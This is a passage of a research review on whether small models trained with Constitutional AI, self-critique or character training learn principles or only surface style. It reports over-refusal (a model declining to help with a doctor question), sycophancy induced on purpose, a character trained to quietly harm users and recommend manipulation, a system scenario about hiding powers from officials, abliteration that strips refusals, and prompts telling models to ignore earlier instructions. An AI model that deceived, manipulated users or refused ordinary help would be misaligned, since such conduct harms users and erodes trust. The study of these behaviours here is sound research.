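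Anthropic's model didn't loop as Llama 3 8B did, and its stock phrases came from too much reinforcement learning, whereas Zhang blames the text used to fine-tune Llama. Still, Anthropic's model was more than six times the size of Llama 3 8B, and it also learned a habit of adding a friendly closing, even where it made no sense. Its greater size didn't prevent it from copying surface features, but may have made the result less conspicuous, since a misplaced kind word is easier to overlook than a page of smileys. In Anthropic's example, the stock phrase follows a sound answer, so stock phrases alone are poor evidence that a model has learned nothing of substance.

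Anthropic reduced the problem by changing the training. The researchers reworded some principles to discourage accusatory or overdone answers. They also found it better to train the preference model on the feedback model's probabilities, such as 60 to 40, and not just on which answer won. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities became extreme, and the team got better behaviour by limiting them to between 40 and 60%. Zhang's DPO used only the winner, so a near tie like the bank robber pair counted as much as a clear case. This is another difference between the two experiments that is unrelated to model size.

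Larger models can repeat themselves too. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion parameters that repeated itself in 46% of its self-generated answers, compared with 6% for a commercial model on the same questions. Preference training on only 218 pairs made the repetition worse. The model's developers had converted it to process text one byte at a time, which is unusual and may have contributed to the repetition. Among small models, Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) found in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* that self-critique clearly reduced harm in Llama-based models of about 8 billion parameters and reduced it less in others of 7 to 9 billion.

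The rerun weakens the claim about size a little further. If deleting emojis and duplicate sentences is enough to prevent the loops, then they came more from unclean data than from the lack of an ability that emerges with scale. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, did the cleaning, but a simple script might work as well. Zhang planned to compare the two but completed only the GPT-4o-mini version. The data explanation remains a plausible hypothesis until somebody runs the held-out tests. A direct test of the claim about size would put models of several sizes through the same process with the same data filters.

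### Two experiments with Qwen models

Later work on Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, shows in more detail what small models can and can't do for themselves. *Constitutional AI Beat Every Method I'd Tried*, a post on a personal blog, describes deliberately making an 8B model sycophantic and then trying to undo it. The constitution had seven principles, including one against changing an answer just because the user disagrees.

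The author first tested whether the model could criticize itself, using 50 prompts. Self-revision cut sycophancy by 44% when the user made a factual claim, but raised it by 8% when the user wanted feedback on a piece of writing or a solution. The model flagged sycophancy in 60% of its answers to these feedback prompts, while a larger judge model found it in only 12%. The author suggests that the model can check a claim about the colour of a lychee against its factual knowledge, but has nothing comparable for checking its praise of a poem. Revisions of imaginary faults then changed the style but not the behaviour. The percentages are rough because there were only 25 prompts of each kind, but they suggest that a small model's ability to criticize itself depends on the principle it is applying as well as on its size.

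The author therefore used a 72-billion-parameter model as the critic for the actual training, which makes the rest of the experiment a form of distillation. The critic produced 2,683 revisions, which the author used in two ways. The scores below measure overall sycophancy, where lower is better.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Made sycophantic | 0.447 |
| Then fine-tuned on the revisions | 0.348 |
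| Then trained with DPO, revision against original answer | 0.166 |
| Original model, before any of this training | 0.256 |

The fine-tuned version learned to sound measured and to hold its position when challenged. But when a user wrote "I really like the argument" about a text on the Roman Empire, it completely agreed with the user's "insightful analysis". The author concludes that the model imitated the tone of the revisions without learning to judge the content, and that DPO worked because it also showed the model what was wrong with the original answers.

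That conclusion fits Zhang's view that the copying began in fine-tuning. It seems to conflict with Hugging Face's sarcastic model, in which DPO strengthened the tone. However, the paired answers used to train that model differed consistently in sarcasm, while here they differed mostly in sycophancy. The size of the gap is less certain. The DPO run made four times as many updates, and the revisions were about 10% longer than the originals, which the author acknowledges may have helped. The 72B model that wrote the revisions also judged the results, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own.

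In *Dense, on-policy, or both?*, Kirkby and O'Neill (2026) of the AI infrastructure company Baseten trained a model without using a larger one as the teacher. They made two copies of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and put a constitution in the prompt of only one, the teacher. The other copy, the student, answered prompts about violence, crime and privacy. The teacher then assigned a probability to each word the student had written. Training made the student more likely to use a word if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student had, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one.

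Kirkby and O'Neill tested the student on 50 nonsense questions, such as how to restructure code review once developers accept every AI suggestion unchanged. The constitution called for honesty, but the training prompts were about harm, so this comes close to testing a principle that training did not demonstrate. The student rejected more of the nonsense questions than the original model did. It also refused none of the sensible rewrites of other questions from the same benchmark, so it had not simply become more negative. Kirkby and O'Neill caution that the experiment can't establish whether the student had acquired anything like a principle, and 50 questions from one benchmark are a narrow basis. But the result is evidence against the idea that a model this small can't teach itself anything.

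They also tried a method much closer to Constitutional AI. They had the 4B model assess and refine its own answers against the constitution over three rounds, then trained it on the final versions. The trained model did no better on the nonsense questions than the original.

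## Removing the critique or changing the principles

Comparing a model before and after constitutional training shows whether the training worked, but not which part mattered. To find that out, researchers have to change one part at a time. If a model learns from the principles, removing the critique or swapping one principle for another should change the result. Researchers have run only a few such experiments, and changing the principles usually made surprisingly little difference.

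### Revisions without a critique

Bai and colleagues tested both removing the critique and changing the principles in 2022. For the first test, they had models of several sizes revise their answers to provocative requests, either after writing a critique or directly. A 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on human judgments about harm scored the revisions. Smaller models generally wrote less harmful revisions when they had written a critique first. For larger models, revisions that followed a critique scored only slightly better.

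A small model may need to spell out a fault before it can fix it, while a large one can do both at once. But it is unclear how much the content of the critique matters. Bai and colleagues read samples from their 52-billion-parameter model and found that its critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. Perhaps writing about harm leads to a better answer even when the criticism is wrong. This could be tested by giving the model a critique written for a different request. If the revisions improved just as much, the content of the critique would not explain the improvement.

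In one published example from this large model, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the draft gives practical tips. The first revision calls stealing unethical and illegal, advises against it, and mentions food banks. In the second critique, the model calls the answer perfect. In the third, it recommends stronger terms, and the revision adds "Please do not commit a crime." In the fourth, it objects that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, although the user never mentioned a child, and the revision drops the legal point. The model stopped helping with the theft in the first round, and the later critiques changed little except the phrasing. Bai and colleagues report that the first revision often removes most of the harmful content and later ones make only minor improvements.

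"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" also varied the number of principles that each round of revision could draw from. A longer list did not make the revisions less harmful. The researchers expected a longer list to make the revisions more varied, which would help the later reinforcement learning, but they did not measure variety. The harmlessness result is only weak evidence that individual principles don't matter, because many of the 16 were similar and addressed harm in general. The preference model also scored harmlessness as a whole, so its scores might not have reflected an improvement on one narrow point.

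These results are now mostly of historical interest, because today's small models are far more capable than those of 2022 and may depend less on a written critique. Bai and colleagues also compared the revisions, not models trained on them. Their main models all learned from revisions that followed a critique, so the comparison doesn't show whether a model trained on revisions written without a critique would have behaved differently.

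### Four small models as their own critics

Chacón Menke and Tan also studied self-critique without training the models, using four newer small ones: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and R1-Llama. R1-Llama is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its much larger reasoning model, R1. It writes out its reasoning before it answers.

Such models normally come with safety training, which would have made the effect of self-critique hard to see. The researchers therefore used versions that had undergone *abliteration*, a technique that suppresses refusals. It removes one direction closely linked to refusing from the model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model produces as it processes text.

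Each model answered 90 prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, with 15 from each of six categories such as cybercrime, harassment and misinformation. The model was then told to check whether its answer was harmful, unethical, dangerous or illegal, and to recommend refusing "if necessary". Without the words "if necessary", the models tended to criticize harmless answers. Finally, the model rewrote its answer based on the critique. A HarmBench classifier judged both answers. The first version of the paper by Chacón Menke and Tan gives the following averages.

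| Model | Harmful first answers | Harmful revised answers | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama 8B | 46.7% | 8.9% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 18.9% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.9% | 26.7% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.1% | 56.7% | 30% |

All four models improved, so a model of this size can often repair a harmful answer when asked. The ranking is less certain, because Llama and Gemma differed by only seven prompts out of 90 after revision. Chacón Menke and Tan first described the two as comparable, but in the final version they group Gemma with Qwen as models that improved only a little. Qwen clearly did worse than the other three.

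Self-critique failed in two ways. Gemma and Qwen mostly failed to identify harmful answers, and some critiques suggested ways to improve the harmful content. Llama often identified the problem but added a warning instead of removing the harmful content. R1-Llama made both mistakes. Cybercrime prompts were especially difficult, and the models often justified their answers as educational.

A revision that gives a warning and then the harmful content is a clear case of imitation, because it sounds principled but still does what the principle forbids. A model fine-tuned on such revisions would learn to do the same. If the model instead fails to notice the harm, its revision would probably resemble the draft, and a new model trained on it would learn little beyond how to answer the request.

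The experiment has no version without a critique, so it can't show how much the critique contributed. The instruction for the rewrite also told the model to refuse politely if the question itself was harmful, and a model could follow that instruction while ignoring its critique. But when the critique had missed the harm, the revision often stayed harmful despite this instruction. The critique may have misled the model, or the model may have failed to recognize the harm both times for the same reason.

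### Knowing what is harmful and saying so

After abliteration, all four models still did fairly well on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, scoring between 66% and 88% across its seven categories. Chacón Menke and Tan conclude that the models still have this knowledge but differ in how well they apply it in an open-ended critique.

Their benchmark results support this more strongly than they point out. On questions about illegal activities, Qwen scored 82% and R1-Llama 77%. Qwen was ahead in six of the seven categories, yet its revisions were harmful more than six times as often as R1-Llama's. Recognizing the harmful option in a list is evidently easier than raising harm in a critique. This counts against Scott Alexander's hope that self-critique will connect a model's knowledge of ethics to its behaviour.

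Results from another test fit Qwen's failure but don't predict how the other models did. In this test, models read about everyday situations and judge whether someone's behaviour is wrong. Qwen answered 73.7% of the questions correctly before abliteration and 53.7% afterwards, where guessing would give about 50%. After abliteration, it almost always answered "no", meaning that nothing was wrong. A model with that habit is unlikely to criticize its own answers well. But R1-Llama scored only 56.2% and reduced harm the most, while Gemma scored 71.8% and often missed the harm.

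The 20-point fall also points to the study's main weakness. Abliteration is supposed to remove refusals and leave everything else intact, but it damaged some models more than others. Qwen lost 9 points on school mathematics problems, while Llama lost almost none. Gemma lost 10 points on SafetyBench's questions about physical health and 7 on those about illegal activities. Gemma and Qwen, the two models worst at self-critique, were also the two that abliteration had damaged most. Chacón Menke and Tan suggest that abliteration disrupted the link between moral understanding and its application in these models. If so, their results are weak evidence of how an undamaged Gemma or Qwen would do.

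The modified models also came from four different Hugging Face accounts, so their creators may have applied the technique differently. A better comparison would use models with little safety training, like the early Mistral model in Hugging Face's recipe.

R1-Llama's result suggests that reasoning about a case helps. It started from the same pretrained model as Llama 3.1 8B, but its revisions were harmful about half as often. In its written reasoning before a refusal, it often considered the user's intent and the risks. Chacón Menke and Tan observed that these considerations were usually missing when it answered a harmful prompt. This is only a correlation, and the reasoning may have had little influence on the decision. One passage they quote, about staying within "the ethical boundaries set by my programming", refers to nothing in the case and could come before any refusal. R1-Llama also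 gave fewer harmful answers to begin with, and DeepSeek had trained it on a larger model's output, so reasoning is not the only difference between the two models.

### Matching the principle to the request

All four models worked with one general instruction about harm. Anthropic's method instead draws a principle at random. In a course project on Mistral 7B Instruct, a plan for stealing an iPhone received a critique about misogyny for this reason. The project also tried a remedy. The model first picked up to three problems with its draft from a fixed list of 13, such as "illegal" or "racist". The procedure then favoured principles that covered more of these problems, and gave extra weight to problems that few principles mention. For the theft, the model picked "harmful, unethical, illegal", so a principle that covers only sexism would not have been selected.

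For about 60% of prompts, the model found no problem with its draft. One training version discarded these prompts and used only matched principles. A mixed version kept them and assigned them random principles, and a third version used random principles for every prompt.

After fine-tuning and DPO, the version with only matched principles did worst. It avoided harm on all ten plain test prompts but on only four of them under the jailbreak, while the other two versions avoided harm on all ten with or without the jailbreak. The obvious explanation is that this version had less training data, since it lost about 1,800 of the 3,000 harmful prompts intended for each stage. The discarded prompts may also have included those that Mistral had already declined to answer, which would have removed some of the clearest refusals.

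The mixed and random versions had the same number of prompts and differed only on MT-Bench, where the mixed version scored 6.15 and the random version 6.01. The improvement is probably noise, because the largest gain among the eight subjects was in mathematics, where principles about harm should make no difference.

Matching principles to requests helps only if the model can find the fault in its draft, and Gemma and Qwen often failed to do so. The prompts all came from a collection meant to provoke harm. Some drafts were surely harmless, but a model that finds no problem in 60% of them is probably missing some harmful ones.

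### Which principles a trained model follows

The Mistral project measured safety as a whole, whereas Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, measured how well a trained model followed each principle. They first collected 185 principles from Anthropic's constitution, a public consultation, psychological research on human values and other sources. Llama 3 8B then used each principle to choose the better answer in pairs that people had already judged. On average, it matched people's choices 57.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The odds of agreement were 27% higher for positively worded principles, such as "Choose the response that is most reliable", than for negatively worded ones, such as "Choose the response that is least unreliable", which raised the agreement rate by about six percentage points.

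The team then cut Anthropic's constitution from 58 principles to 15. They built a network in which principles had stronger links if they tended to favour the same answers. They kept each principle that was well connected, consistently fell into the same cluster and did not duplicate another.

Kyrychenko and colleagues trained one copy of a chat version of Llama 3 8B with all 58 principles and another with the 15, without critique or revision. They used the principles only to decide which of two existing answers counted as better, then trained the model on 11,230 such choices with a preference method similar to DPO. Both copies and the original model then answered 300 new requests. For each of the 58 principles, a separate copy of Llama 3 8B judged whether the trained model's answer or the original model's fitted the principle better. The table shows how often the trained model won on some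 of the principles it followed best and worst.

| Principle | Among the 15? | Model trained with 58 | Model trained with 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Aggression | Yes | 62.7% | 63.3% |
| Medical Advisory Caution | No | 62.0% | 63.3% |
| Minimal Assumptions | No | 60.3% | 64.3% |
| Human Rights Respect | No | 34.3% | 30.7% |
| Friendly Response | No | 25.7% | 23.3% |
| Humanity First | Yes | 24.7% | 24.3% |
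| Ethical Sensitivity | Yes | 23.3% | 21.0% |
| Average of all 58 | | 45.5% | 45.9% |

The averages are below 50%, which means that when the judge applied the principles used in training, it preferred the original model slightly more often than the one trained to follow them.

Including a principle in the constitution also made very little difference to how well the model followed it. The model trained with 15 principles had never used the one about medical advice, yet it followed that principle as well as the model trained with all 58. It had used Humanity First and Ethical Sensitivity, but did badly on both. The paper lists the ten principles the models followed best and the ten they followed worst. Five of the best and four of the worst were among the 15. The two models' win rates differed by no more than six percentage points on any of these 20 principles.

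If the model had learned something different from each principle, removing 43 of the 58 should have had a larger effect. The results fit a simpler account, in which training on these choices made the model more cautious in general. Greater caution would help on principles about aggression or medical advice and could hurt on one about friendliness. The trained models still did better on a test for needless refusals, where lower is better. The original model scored 0.56, the model trained with 58 principles 0.42 and the model trained with 15 principles 0.39. Both trained models also resisted jailbreaks better. The training was therefore useful for safety, although the improvement depended little on which principles were on the list.

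### Negative and positive wording

Eight of the ten principles the models followed best were worded negatively, and eight of the ten they followed worst were worded positively. This reverses the earlier result, in which positive principles agreed better with people's choices. Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that models do best with clear rules about actions and struggle with abstract goals such as benefiting humanity, because they can't adjust for context as people do.

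The wording may not be the cause. Negative principles on the list were often about caution and positive ones about rights or ethics, so the subject varied along with the wording. Ethical Sensitivity, the principle the models followed worst, was negatively worded. The judge may also have contributed, because a short, careful answer says little and so has an advantage whenever the judge has to choose the "least" aggressive or presumptuous response. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would have to train one model on the positive form of a principle and another on the negative form.

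A small validation test gives some idea of how much the judge depended on the principle. Kyrychenko and colleagues wrote 50 examples for ten principles, each with an answer that fitted the principle and one that didn't. Llama 3 8B chose the intended answer 90.0% of the time with the right principle and 77.1% of the time with a principle written for a different example. The team explains that many principles also applied to the other examples. The intended answers may also have been better in general. Either way, changing the principle often leaves the judge's choice, and therefore the training data, unchanged. This may be why the two constitutions had such similar effects.

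The judge did respond to the principles to some extent. It compared the same pairs of answers under every principle, and the trained model's win rate ranged from 23% to 63% depending on the principle.

### One principle, several readings

For some principles, it isn't clear what following them would mean. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) compare the problem to the way courts read laws. They adapted 56 rules from the constitution of Anthropic's Claude models and had five other models judge whether answers from real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. The five models had 27 to 70 billion parameters, so none was small. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations, and for two rules, this happened in more than 85%. One of those two requires the answer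 to recognize a right to equality and fair treatment, and the other to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

The models probably disagree partly because most ordinary conversations have nothing to do with such rules. For example, one model might decide that a soup recipe complies with the rule about equality because it discriminates against nobody, and another that it fails because it doesn't mention equality. The models might agree more often on requests that raise the issue directly.

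The verdict in the recipe example depends on whether the rule is read narrowly, by its exact words, or broadly, by its purpose. He and colleagues studied cases where the two readings led to opposite verdicts. Without further instructions, the models' verdicts usually matched the broad reading, but this varied with the model and the rule. Disagreement generally fell when the prompt specified how to read the rule.

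Changing the wording helped even more. He and colleagues had a model revise five rules, then measured disagreement among 12 ways of reading each one, on a scale where 0 means complete agreement. One rule required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. When it was revised to say that answers must not "promote or condone" them, disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Read literally, the original rule would reject almost any answer about an unrelated topic such as soup, while the revised rule would accept it. A similar change to a rule about respecting privacy reduced disagreement from 0.345 to 0.096. Three of the five revisions turned a positive demand into a prohibition, and most of the people who compared the old and new versions saw no substantial change in meaning.

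This suggests that the *C3AI* models may also have done better on negative principles because compliance with a prohibition is easier to recognize. The two rules that caused the most disagreement closely resemble Universal Equality Rights and Humanity First, two of the principles that the *C3AI* models followed worst. Both teams took them from Anthropic's constitution. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. If the judge had been unsure, the win rates should have been near 50%, but they were between 24% and 29%. The rule about making few assumptions was also among the five with the most disagreement, yet the *C3AI* models did well on its counterpart.

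Ambiguity in a principle also limits the score a model can reach on any test of it. Suppose a small model has fully learned a broad reading of a privacy rule, and the broad and narrow readings give different verdicts on 30% of the test cases. A judge applying the narrow reading will give the model 70%, and the missing 30% will look like a failure to learn. Ambiguity causes the same problem in training. If "harm" means physical injury in one critique and includes hurt feelings in the next, the model will be trained on both readings under the same principle.

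### How much depends on the principle

In small models, a general instruction to avoid harm seems to matter more than the particular principles. With only one broad instruction, Llama 3.1 8B reduced its harmful answers by nearly three quarters. Removing 43 of 58 principles had almost no effect on what another Llama model learned.

A model that had internalized a general concern about harm and a model that had learned a cautious manner would both behave much the same if the list of principles changed, so this result doesn't prove that the models only imitate. Many of the 58 principles follow from the same idea, and someone who understands why hurting people is wrong could do without most of them.

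The principles in these experiments were mostly consistent, so swapping them was unlikely to change much. The models' answers differed clearly in the earlier experiment by Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn, where one constitution required a 7B model to be subordinate to humans and two others did not. A better experiment would use principles that require opposite responses to the same requests. One model might learn to respect a user's informed choice to take a risk, and another to discourage the risk. If both then gave the same cautious answer to a new question about free solo climbing, the principles would not have influenced that answer.

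## Training characters into small open models

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) used constitutions that differ from one another much more than those in the previous experiments. The team trained 11 characters into small models, including a poetic assistant, a sycophantic one and one that quietly tries to harm the user. Their work, which appeared in November 2025, was the first open version of *character training*, which companies such as Anthropic use to shape an assistant's manner and apparent values. In mid-2026, Lambert (2026), a member of the team, still described the field as largely unexplored in public research.

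The team used versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B already trained for conversation. Each model learns from a stronger model that plays the character the constitution describes, and then from texts it writes about itself. No model criticizes or revises its own answers, so the experiments can't show what self-critique adds, but they do bear on whether a small model can learn more than a tone from written principles.

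### A constitution in the first person

Each constitution is a list of ten or more statements that the model could make about itself. The one for a character named *flourishing* has 15, and most of them come from an earlier Anthropic experiment with the principle "do what's best for humanity". In shortened form, the model states that it:

- is direct and honest, even when the truth is unwelcome
- avoids middle positions, since playing both sides is also a point of view
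- considers many perspectives, but openly disagrees with views it finds unethical, extreme or factually wrong
- helps with the legal reading of a request that could be legal or illegal
- gives facts about risky activities and explains the risks, without encouraging anyone
- assumes good intentions until it has a reason not to
- loves humanity, puts humanity's good above its own and avoids harming it

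The last item condenses nine statements that describe an attitude and by themselves determine the right response in few cases. The statement about legal and illegal readings, by contrast, specifies how the model should handle an ambiguous question.

### From the constitution to the training data

Training starts with distillation. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, receives the constitution in its *system prompt*, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and answers in character. The team wrote the first words of GLM's reasoning so that it would begin by considering how to express its traits. The small model answers the same prompts without the constitution. DPO then trains the small model to prefer GLM's answers to its own, which also reinforces any differences between them that are unrelated to character.

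Some prompts came from the *LIMA* dataset. For each statement in a constitution, the team also wrote five prompts designed to elicit the behavior it describes, and Llama 3.3 70B generated similar ones to bring the total to about 50. One prompt for the flourishing character was a question about how safe Ozempic is.

The distillation data contains only requests and final answers. The team removed the constitution and GLM's reasoning, and had instructed GLM not to reveal or comment on its traits. The small model is therefore trained on an explanation only where an answer happens to include one.

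The next stage, introspection, adds explanations to the training target. The distilled model writes 10,000 responses to ten prompts for texts such as a letter to its earlier self, a Wikipedia-style biography, or an account of what drives it and why. It also generates 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. Supervised fine-tuning on these 12,000 texts completes the training. In one of them, a nonchalant version of Llama expands its name to "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and lists "eight guiding principles".

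These explanations have two limitations as a way to teach reasoning. The model had the constitution in its prompt when it wrote them, so it may have mostly rephrased the constitution. The prompts were also about the model's character in general, not about why a particular request deserves a particular answer.

Introspection still affected the model's other writing as well as its descriptions of itself. Before any of this training, Llama wrote about snow and moonlight when asked for a haiku. The humorous version still wrote about snowflakes after distillation, but after introspection its haiku began with "My thoughts are popcorn".

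It is less clear that the explanations improve behaviour. *Character training induces motivation clarification* argues that this kind of training leads a model to state its motives. The post follows the distillation stage, but its subject is GPT-4.1, which is not a small model. Its author finds it plausible that the stated motives are a by-product and contribute nothing to any deeper improvement.

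### Choosing between traits

A model trained to describe itself as loving will probably do so when asked, so Maiya and colleagues measured its preferences indirectly. They gave the model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without saying which. The model then answered an ordinary user request, and GLM judged which trait the answer expressed. The team drew the pairs from a list of 144 traits and converted 25,000 judgments into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A trait's rating rises when the model chooses it over another, and rises more if the other trait has a high rating.

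Before training, the three models ranked the traits quite differently, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. After training on the constitution for a loving character, the correlation was 0.87. The measure also showed differences between similar characters. The flourishing constitution made Llama more concerned with ethics and less sycophantic, while the loving one made it gentler and more contemplative.

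The models also chose opposing traits less often, although the constitutions describe only wanted behaviour. Maiya and colleagues conclude that the models learned the spirit of the constitution as well as its letter. Elo ratings are relative, so some traits had to fall when others rose, but the fall in the opposing traits is still informative. However, most of the 144 traits describe manner, and a model that had learned only a gentle tone would also choose "gentle" over "arrogant". The three models may also have become more alike because they all learned from GLM, which then judged the results.

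### Telling the model to drop the character

The team then tested whether the models would stay in character when instructed not to. Each model answered 500 prompts, then answered them again with each of eight instructions attached. One instruction was to ignore role-play and respond in a way that "feels true to your real identity", and another was to try very hard to be neutral. A classifier, itself a small language model, predicted which of the 11 characters each answer came from. The team counted a character as persisting if the classifier could still identify it.

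Models given a character by a system prompt lost it easily and often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. *Activation steering* pushes a model's internal activations in a fixed direction while it writes. Characters created this way persisted well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. Trained characters persisted best on average, and adding introspection to distillation made them more persistent.

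Steering also tended to exaggerate. When asked about vaccines, a Llama model steered to be sarcastic produced a stream of capital letters and hyphens. GLM judged the trained models more coherent than the steered ones in 78% to 94% of comparisons, depending on the model. The trained models also clearly beat the prompted ones on Llama and Qwen, but on Gemma they won only 57% of comparisons.

The comparison with system prompts is somewhat unfair because several of the eight instructions tell the model to ignore earlier instructions or return to its normal self. A prompted model can only follow these by dropping the character, whereas a trained model has no earlier instruction to ignore, and the character may now be its normal self. The requests for a neutral tone are a fairer test, but a model that stays sarcastic after one is also failing to do what the user asked.

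Another test avoided this problem. The original model answered a prompt in its usual style, the user replied "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the next answer. The table gives the classifier's F1 score for recognizing the character in that answer, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Distillation only | Distillation and introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
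| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

### Persistence and judgment

A deeply trained style would pass all these tests. The classifier can recognize a poetic answer by its metaphors, whether or not the model decides anything differently. *Persona Cartography*, a 2026 project, used a modified version of the method to train personality traits into models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. The project could then strengthen, reverse or combine the traits with simple arithmetic on the trained weights. A tendency that can be adjusted this way could easily persist despite a request for neutrality, without involving any judgment.

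Maiya and colleagues write that character training changes "manner over content". In their example, a user asks where to buy steroids. The original Llama declines, and so do five trained versions, one with a joke about Arnold Schwarzenegger and another with a metaphor about rivers. Like the sarcastic Mistral, the trained versions refuse in a new voice.

Another example suggests that more can change. When a user asks how to convince a doctor that an MRI is unnecessary, the original Llama replies that it can't advise on deceiving a doctor. After distillation, the flourishing version's answer allows for the possibility that the user is worried about claustrophobia or cost, and suggests questions to ask the doctor. The statement about assuming good intentions implies such an answer, and here it affected whether the user got help. But the team selected this example, and the prompts written for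 that statement may have included similar requests.

Introspection made the characters more persistent but sometimes made them follow their constitutions less closely. The flourishing model began to soften its answers with phrases like "As someone who cares about your health and wellbeing", although its constitution opens with a call for directness. Under its constitution, the malicious character should avoid revealing its intentions, but after introspection it openly recommended "strategic manipulation techniques" to a user who had been arguing with a partner. The team found the distilled version more subtle, but also more likely to revert to behaving like an ordinary assistant. These observations come from reading samples and are only suggestive, but they are a reason not to treat persistence as a measure of how well a model follows its principles.

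The paper's best evidence that training changed more than tone comes from multiple-choice tests. The malicious constitution calls for advice that sounds plausible but misleads. Training with it lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 67.4% to 53.9%, while the flourishing and loving constitutions lowered it only to 64.1% and 65.3%. A change in tone can't easily explain the additional wrong answers. However, the distillation data contained many subtly wrong answers, so the model had seen this behaviour demonstrated, though in another format.

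The flourishing constitution did not bring a similar gain in truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model rates true answers above common misconceptions, the flourishing Qwen scored 47.9%, down from 54.7%. This drop is about four times its standard error, though Maiya and colleagues describe only the malicious character's losses as notable. The loving Qwen lost about as much, so the training in general probably caused the drop. Gemma's score barely changed and Llama's fell by three points. The test uses the probabilities a model gives to listed answers, so it doesn't directly measure honesty in conversation, but the results show no sign that the models had learned to apply the principle.

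None of the paper's tests was designed to check whether the model can make a judgment that the constitution implies but the training never illustrated. *A list of research directions in character training*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes testing whether the model follows the stated priorities when a scenario forces a choice between two values in the constitution. Researchers have since tried other tests that measure more than tone.

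### Moral dilemmas

*Side Effects of Character Training*, an anonymous 2026 conference submission, tests the 11 characters on Qwen 2.5 7B with dilemmas about AI systems, such as whether to accept an algorithm built on data collected without consent. The models judged one another's answers against each constitution. Training raised a model's rating on its own constitution by an average of 156 points, which corresponds to a score about two and a half times the original Qwen's. The sycophantic character gained 241 points. The flourishing character, which the paper calls *goodness*, gained only 15 points, which corresponds to a score about 9% higher.

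The authors suggest that Qwen's earlier safety training had left little room for improvement. This is plausible, but it also means the test provides almost no evidence that the flourishing model had learned to apply its principles. The largest gains were in sycophancy, humour and mathematical style, which a judge can recognize from the wording. The main text and appendix are also inconsistent about whether the tested models had gone through introspection.

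The sarcastic model scored higher on malice than the malicious model, 140 points to 115. The paper presents this as a harmful side effect, but its examples suggest another explanation. When asked whether a traffic system should hide its growing powers from city officials, the sarcastic model answers "Oh yes!" and then mocks the idea as "delightfully Orwellian". The judge took this as advocating deception. If such misreadings were common, some of the sarcastic model's malice score came from judges missing its irony.

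### Defending a character's beliefs

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used the method to train Qwen 3 8B and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B as historical figures such as Charles Darwin. Each test began with the model apparently asserting something false that the figure would have believed, for example that light travels through an invisible ether. The researchers then either replied that many experts disagree or asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

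The character-trained 8B model defended such claims 42% of the time and reasoned from them 54% of the time, compared with 17% and 26% for a version fine-tuned on 300 answers in character. The character-trained 70B model scored higher, at 62% and 70%. Reasoning from a belief takes more than a Victorian tone, so these results are some evidence that even the 8B model learned more than a style of speech. But the researchers kept a detailed description of the character in the prompt during testing, so the results only show what training adds to such a prompt.

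They also used a *probe*, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether it represents a statement as true. On a scale from 0 for false to 1 for true, character training raised the scores for the period beliefs by 0.09 in the 8B model and by 0.12 in the 70B model, where the change was clearest. Both shifts are small compared with the change in behaviour, so a model may defend a claim that it still mostly represents as false.

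### Gambles in an unfamiliar format

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, came closest to testing a judgment that training had not shown. Their constitutions describe an agent that is cautious with money and other resources, because such an agent might accept a modest payment to cooperate with people instead of gambling on seizing power. They also specify how cautious it should be. The value of gaining $x$ dollars is

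$$u(x) = -e^{-0.01x},$$

so each extra dollar matters less than the one before. For this agent, a coin flip for $100 is worth about $38, and it should prefer a certain $40. But a 75% chance of $600 is worth about $138, so it should turn down a certain $5. A merely timid agent would take the $5.

Of the four models, only Qwen3.5-9B was small. The others had 12 to 31 billion parameters. As in Kirkby and O'Neill's experiment, a copy of the model with the constitution in its prompt scored the words that the student wrote. The students trained on open-ended situations about topics such as personal finance and charity grants. The researchers excluded choices between two options with numerical probabilities because the main test used that format. For comparison, they trained other copies directly on the test's format, some with worked answers.

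All four models followed the constitution well when it was in the prompt. After training without it, the two Gemma models came close to that level on the main test, while the two Qwen models improved much less and soon levelled off. The Qwen models did better when the format changed, for instance when words such as "likely" replaced numbers. On four such variations, the best student of each Qwen model chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the copies trained on the test's format. Without the menu, those copies often still used the template for a careful answer from their training, but put the whole budget on the gamble.

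Each high score is the best of 12 students trained on different constitutions, so it may shrink on retesting. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (2026), which used a different method to train behavioural tendencies into small models, reports that its early gains disappeared when retested. The four variations also mostly reward caution, so an overly cautious model could score well. A 31-billion-parameter Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion.

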